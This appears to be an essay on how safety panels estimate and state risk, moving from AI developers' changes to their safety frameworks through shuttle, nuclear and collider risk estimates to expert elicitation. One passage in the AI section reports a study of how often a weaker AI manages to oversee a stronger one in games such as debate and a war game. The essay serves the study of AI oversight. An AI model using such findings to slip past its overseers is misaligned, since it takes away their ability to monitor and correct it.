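| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion, April 2025 | Criterion | Whether OpenAI expected a model to reach High |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard, May 2025 | Criterion | Whether it could have released Opus 4 under the old wording |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | Criterion | Whether it expected to have to pause soon |
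| Anthropic raises its AI research threshold, by September 2026 | Criterion, while the models also improved | Whether current models would meet the old threshold |
| Anthropic's misalignment rating goes from "very low" to "low", August 2026 | Evidence, and perhaps the models | How much the stronger internal model contributed |
| Astra goes from "cannot rule out" to "Critical", September 2026 | Probably evidence | Whether new results or greater caution decided it |
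| OpenAI divides its catastrophic risk work, July 2026 | Reviewers | Whether a model has received a different rating as a result |
| Anthropic pauses general releases, November 2026 | Apparently the criterion | Which standard its models must now meet |

### Loosening or learning

A suspicious reader could conclude that developers write strict rules while the danger is distant and loosen them when the rules begin to cost money. The timing of two changes at Anthropic supports this view. The company narrowed its security standard about a week before the standard would have applied, and raised its research threshold after its tests could no longer rule out that a model had reached the old one. Employees who write the rules also own shares in companies that profit from releases.

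Developers can answer that the timing proves little. In 2023, nobody had tried to decide whether a real model could replace a junior researcher. As Anthropic found with its thresholds, a rule's flaws show up when a model gets close to it, so honest corrections and self-serving ones would come at the same time. Anthropic's old research threshold was a poor guide to danger, since AI could speed up research dramatically before it could do any one person's whole job. The new threshold at least refers to acceleration directly.

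The learning explanation is strongest for tests and thresholds, where the companies learned from experience with real models. It is weaker for the pause pledge. Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had competitors. It can fairly say that it had hoped governments and other companies would adopt similar rules, and that most of them didn't, but this concerns politics and competition and gives no reason to think that an inadequately protected model is less dangerous.

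Developers have also made some stricter choices. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 extra biological safeguards although it judged the model to be below the threshold for novel weapons, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Much of the loosening has been in the written rules, whereas executives made these stricter choices case by case, so the public is safer only as long as they keep choosing caution.

An easy test would help show which of the two readings is right. Anthropic could ask its staff the old question about each new model, with a proper probability scale, and publish the answers beside the result under the new threshold. If the old threshold was just badly worded, the company would lose little by showing that a model had passed it.

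## Asking the panel for numbers

When Anthropic raised a risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, readers could not tell whether the company thought the danger had doubled or grown a hundredfold. Probabilities would have shown the size of the change. People can also compare a probability with a limit, add it to other risks and later check it against what happened. A panel that approves a launch has judged the risk to be small enough, whether or not anyone writes down a figure. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when doing nothing is an option, decision-makers must rely on rough probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgements.

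Many engineers would still rather not give a number. Managers can choose a figure to suit a decision they have already made, and a calculation leaves out accidents that nobody has thought of. The space shuttle is a good test of the arguments for and against giving numbers, because people estimated its risk many times during its 135 missions.

### One shuttle, many estimates

Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written after the Challenger accident, reports that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. Estimates of the chance that the main engines would fail varied just as much. The manufacturer's engineers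 said 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at Marshall said 1 in 300, the managers above them said 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

The managers' figure did not come from flight records. Solid-fuel rockets had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Because the shuttle had two boosters, even a rate of 1 in 100 for each would mean a failure on about 1 flight in 50. NASA replied that crewed spaceflight relied on engineering judgement. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* describes how NASA used that judgement in a safety study for Galileo, a plutonium-powered probe due to launch on a shuttle. Boosters like the shuttle's had failed on about 1 launch in 40, but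 NASA set that record aside and put the chance of failure at 1 in 1,000, or as little as 1 in 10,000.

NASA had disliked such calculations since Apollo, when one gave a chance of success below 5%. The Administrator stopped the work because he feared the numbers could do irreparable harm. Six crews then landed on the Moon and came home. The calculation was therefore probably far too pessimistic, though Jones thinks awareness of the danger made the Apollo engineers more careful.

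The night before the Challenger launch, NASA asked Roger Boisjoly to quantify his worry about the cold, and he couldn't. A number might have helped. In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published an analysis that used data from 23 earlier launches to fit a curve relating temperature to O-ring damage. They estimated that the chance of a field joint failing catastrophically was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. The 13% is shaky because no shuttle had flown with joints below 53°F, so they had to extend the curve far beyond the data. The comparison is more useful, since it suggests that a short delay would have removed most of the danger. But the statisticians had far more time than Boisjoly, and they already knew which joint had failed.

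With hindsight, NASA judged the early shuttle flights to be much more dangerous than it had thought. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied what NASA had learned in 30 years to the shuttle as it had been at important points in its history. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the estimate for the first flight as a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%. It later rose by about 80%, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more debris began to hit the shuttle.

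A study for NASA just after the Challenger accident had put the risk at 1 in 78, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. These are the main estimates beside the shuttle's record:

| Estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA's managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| NASA's working engineers, before Challenger | About 1 in 100 |
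| Study for NASA, just after Challenger | 1 in 78 |
| Limited risk calculation, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| NASA's later estimate for the first flight | 1 in 12 |
| Record, 1981–2011 | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 |

If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been less than 1 in a million. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, it would have been about 39%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the managers' figure, but it doesn't show which of the more reasonable estimates is right. Even after 30 years and 14 deaths, it is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average risk anywhere from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19.

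The shuttle's engineers also could not have calculated the risk correctly. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed calculation would have shown at the time, mainly because of dangers that people understood only after the two accidents. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) reports that new rockets have failed significantly more often in their early flights than risk assessments predicted.

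Benjamin and colleagues want analysts to add a margin for such dangers. Early in a rocket's life, the total risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz family and three times for the American Atlas. For Delta, whose makers developed it from an older rocket by replacing unreliable parts, the two were about equal. Multiplying a calculated risk of 1 in 500 by five gives 1 in 100. Any such factor is crude, but leaving it out means assuming that the analysts have identified every danger. In 2014, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel likewise urged NASA to keep a healthy margin between the calculated risk of SLS and Orion and the highest risk it would accept.

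### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear regulators had a similar argument in the 1970s. In 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, started with events such as a broken pipe and worked out what would follow if each safety system in turn worked or failed. They estimated each system's chance of failure from data on its parts and on human error. They multiplied the probabilities along each path and added the results for all the paths that ended in a melted core. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, that path has a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year. The total estimated chance of a core melt was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

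The study's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with the danger from meteors, and critics of nuclear power attacked both the comparison and the numbers. Congressman Morris Udall pressed for a review, and the commission assigned it to a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978, the group reported that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". It praised the method but called the summary a poor description of the study. In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the overall estimate of risk as reliable.

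Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators worried about most, and the accident involved both a small leak and operators' mistakes. But the team had not allowed for control room instruments so poor that operators couldn't tell what was wrong.

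Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents with melted cores in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That rate, 1 in 5,000, is four times the study's figure. They count Fukushima once, although three reactors melted there, so the rate per reactor is closer to 1 in 3,000. The comparison is rough because Rasmussen's team studied American plants, while the worldwide count includes Chernobyl. An error of a factor of four to seven is respectable for a rate nobody had been able to measure. But a panel with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would have approved a plant based on the study's figure and rejected it based on the accident record.

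### Seven teams, one ammonia plant

Lewis's group doubted the error bounds but had no second calculation to compare with the first. The European Union later funded such a comparison in the ASSURANCE project, which Kurt Lauridsen and colleagues reported in 2002. Seven teams analysed the risk from the same ammonia storage plant. For some accidents, their estimates of the frequency differed by several powers of ten. They also disagreed widely about the consequences of a leak.

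The teams that worked with probabilities still largely agreed on which accidents were the most serious, so their numbers were fairly good for deciding what to fix first, though poor as measurements. But these teams did this work professionally, and engineers know ammonia plants well. The two hospital teams were new to their method and could not agree even on a ranking. A panel reviewing an unfamiliar technology may be more like the hospital teams.

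The spread also shows how much a panel can hide by reporting only one team's figure. An approving authority that sees a single answer with narrow error bounds will probably think the question is settled, because it can't see that the seven teams' answers fall on both sides of its limit.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Error bounds normally cover uncertainty about the inputs to a calculation. They don't cover the possibility that the whole argument contains a flaw. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for very small probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe and A the case in which the argument is sound. Then

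P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

A risk report provides only the first of these quantities, P(X given A). Suppose that a report claims a risk of one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁷

or about one in 10 million, which is 100 times the claimed risk. Ord and colleagues use a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and get about one in a million. The answer depends almost entirely on two guesses. If the analysts did more work and lowered their claim to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

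The guess of 1 in 1,000 for a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, New York, physicists considered whether it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One safety analysis relied on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space all the time, and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. With a chance of only 1 in 10,000 of a mistake at each step, the chance of at least one mistake is

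1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

A mistake would not by itself mean disaster, but it would remove the reason for believing the 2 in a billion.

The argument did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after the collider had been running for five years. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they got a limit of 1 in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original, so the collider had probably been safe even though the argument for its safety was faulty.

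The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano took a better approach to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva. Their 2008 report on black holes gave no probability and made three arguments, each of which was meant to hold if the previous one failed:

1. Any black hole the collider made should evaporate at once.
2. If black holes didn't evaporate, they should keep their electric charge. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would get stuck in the Earth, which has survived them.
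3. If black holes were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Adding arguments reduces the chance that all of them are wrong, provided they don't share the same mistake. This raises a panel's confidence more than making one calculation more precise. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which would require more confidence in an argument than anyone can have.

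One objection to the formula is that more uncertainty could just as well mean less risk. That is true for ordinary probabilities, but when the reported risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. A more worrying objection is that the formula could rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that a pencil has no plausible way to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster. This reply works for pencils but helps little with a new technology for which somebody has described a mechanism that sounds plausible and is probably wrong.

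A panel can also use the formula in reverse, by asking what it would have to believe to approve. Suppose it would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from a collider that might kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. The total probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had justified such a low figure, and wanted further analysis before CERN went ahead. CERN started the collider in 2008 anyway. The calculation identifies the belief that approval would depend on, but it doesn't show that starting the collider was dangerous, because the 0.15% is a limit and nobody knows the real value.

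### How to ask experts for a probability

When there are no data, a panel has to get its numbers from people, and the way it asks affects the answers. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for doing this. One version, called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), works like this:

1. An organiser words the question so precisely that someone could later check the answer, for example "How many of the next 100 valves will stick in this test?"
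2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and how confident they are that the true value lies in between.
3. The organiser shows everybody the answers side by side, without names.
4. The experts discuss the differences. They look for missing evidence and for different readings of the question, but they don't have to agree.
5. Each expert privately makes a second estimate, and the organiser combines these, often by taking the average.

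The second private estimate is meant to prevent what happened in the mock NIH panels, where discussion increased agreement within each panel but not between panels. Experts can change their estimates if they learned something, without feeling they must do so because they were outnumbered.

A simple average gives a careless expert the same influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, developed a way to weight experts by testing them on questions from their own field to which the organiser already knows the answers. For each question, an expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers across the questions.

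The calibration score measures how far the expert's results depart from those shares. If *s* is the share of true answers that fell in a bin, *p* the share that should have, and *N* the number of questions, the organiser calculates

2*N* × the sum over all four bins of *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly. Suppose that there are ten questions. The first expert's bins catch 0, 5, 5 and 0 of the answers, which gives a score of about 0.55. The second expert is overconfident and gives narrow ranges, so the bins catch 3, 2, 2 and 3, for a score of about 0.002.

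Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Otherwise, an expert could earn a large weight by giving uselessly wide ranges. Even if the second expert's information score is twice the first's, the second gets less than 1% of the total weight. An organiser can also give zero weight to experts who fall below a minimum calibration score.

Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 earlier studies. They calculated the weights from some of the questions with known answers and checked the combined forecast on the rest. Weighting by performance beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies. An earlier check by Robert Clemen, in 2008, found an advantage in only nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. The 2017 test provides stronger evidence,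 but Cooke helped run it.

A more basic limit of the method for safety panels is that it tests experts on ordinary quantities, because those have known answers. Someone who can estimate how often a valve sticks may not be good at estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million accident. Calibration questions are therefore better for identifying overconfident experts than for finding one who knows the answer.

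### Numbers for AI risks

Researchers have begun to use these methods for AI. In December 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published models of nine kinds of cyberattack. They divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. The estimates came from human experts and from language models simulating experts, based on their judgments of what an AI model's test scores meant for real attacks. A computer then drew random values from the estimates thousands of times to produce a range for the total harm.

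Breaking a risk into steps lets critics challenge one estimate at a time. But the simulated experts are language models trained on much the same text, so they may share the same mistakes. Their agreement would then be no better evidence than agreement among analysts who all use the same flawed model.

In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to about 0.4% if there were also safeguards such as compulsory screening of DNA orders. Individual estimates varied widely. Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, although tests suggested that a model had already done so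 in 2025. That forecast was one of the few in the study that anyone could check, and its apparent error is a good reason to be cautious about the others.

Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a highly capable system. In 2025, he and his colleagues used four games to estimate how often a weaker AI could successfully oversee a stronger one. For the same gap in general ability, the success rate was about 52% in a debate but only 9% in a war game. Both estimates may be right for their games, but a panel would have to use its own judgment to decide which game is more like supervising a real system.

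Some researchers want companies to adopt numerical limits anyway. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that a developer should set a limit on the risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. Without such a limit, a company decides what is acceptable through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't easily examine the decision. A written limit would also make it obvious when a company had loosened its standard. The company would then pair each measurable sign of danger with a required level of protection and explain why that protection keeps the risk below the limit.

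Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung had proposed a more cautious arrangement in 2024. They thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to decide a release directly, so they wanted companies to use a numerical risk limit to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the thresholds. This is the better arrangement for now, because reviewers can test whether a model has an ability but can't test whether the annual risk is 1 in 10,000. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still describes unsolved problems in both estimating likelihood and choosing an acceptable risk.

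A numerical limit also gives a company a reason to produce an estimate below it, as NASA did for the boosters. The limit will be much more useful if the people who produce the estimate aren't responsible for the release date and have to publish the estimate for each step.

### A number, a range or neither

A panel should give a single number only when engineers have measured the important failure rates in conditions like real use, and when the calculated risk is large compared with the likely effect of a flaw in the argument. A booster failure rate of 1 in 50, based on thousands of flights, nearly meets both conditions, but a figure of one in a billion for a warhead does not. The panel can still report the warhead figure, but it should note beside it that the figure holds only if the barriers are independent, and how confident the panel is that they are.

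Giving a range is more honest in most other cases, and a range can be enough for a decision. Suppose the approving authority will accept a risk of 1 in 100. If the experts' estimates run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 300, the whole range stays below the limit even after doubling it to account for unknown dangers. If they run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the range doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable, and averaging the estimates would hide this. The authority then has to get better evidence, refuse approval, or openly accept that the risk may exceed the limit. The panel should say who gave the highest estimate and why, because that person may know about something the others have missed.

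The panel should give neither an estimate nor a limit when its members can't describe how the accident would happen, or when their estimates differ so much that any limit would fall between them. It can instead use criteria that reviewers are able to judge, and record that it has no usable estimate. This is better than giving a number that somebody will later copy into another calculation without mentioning the doubts about it.

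Panel members can practise by predicting events whose outcomes will soon be known. In 1985, Thiokol's engineers could not prove that NASA would lose a shuttle, but they and the managers could each have written down how many of the next five flights would return with damaged O-rings. Within months, everyone would have known whose judgement was better.
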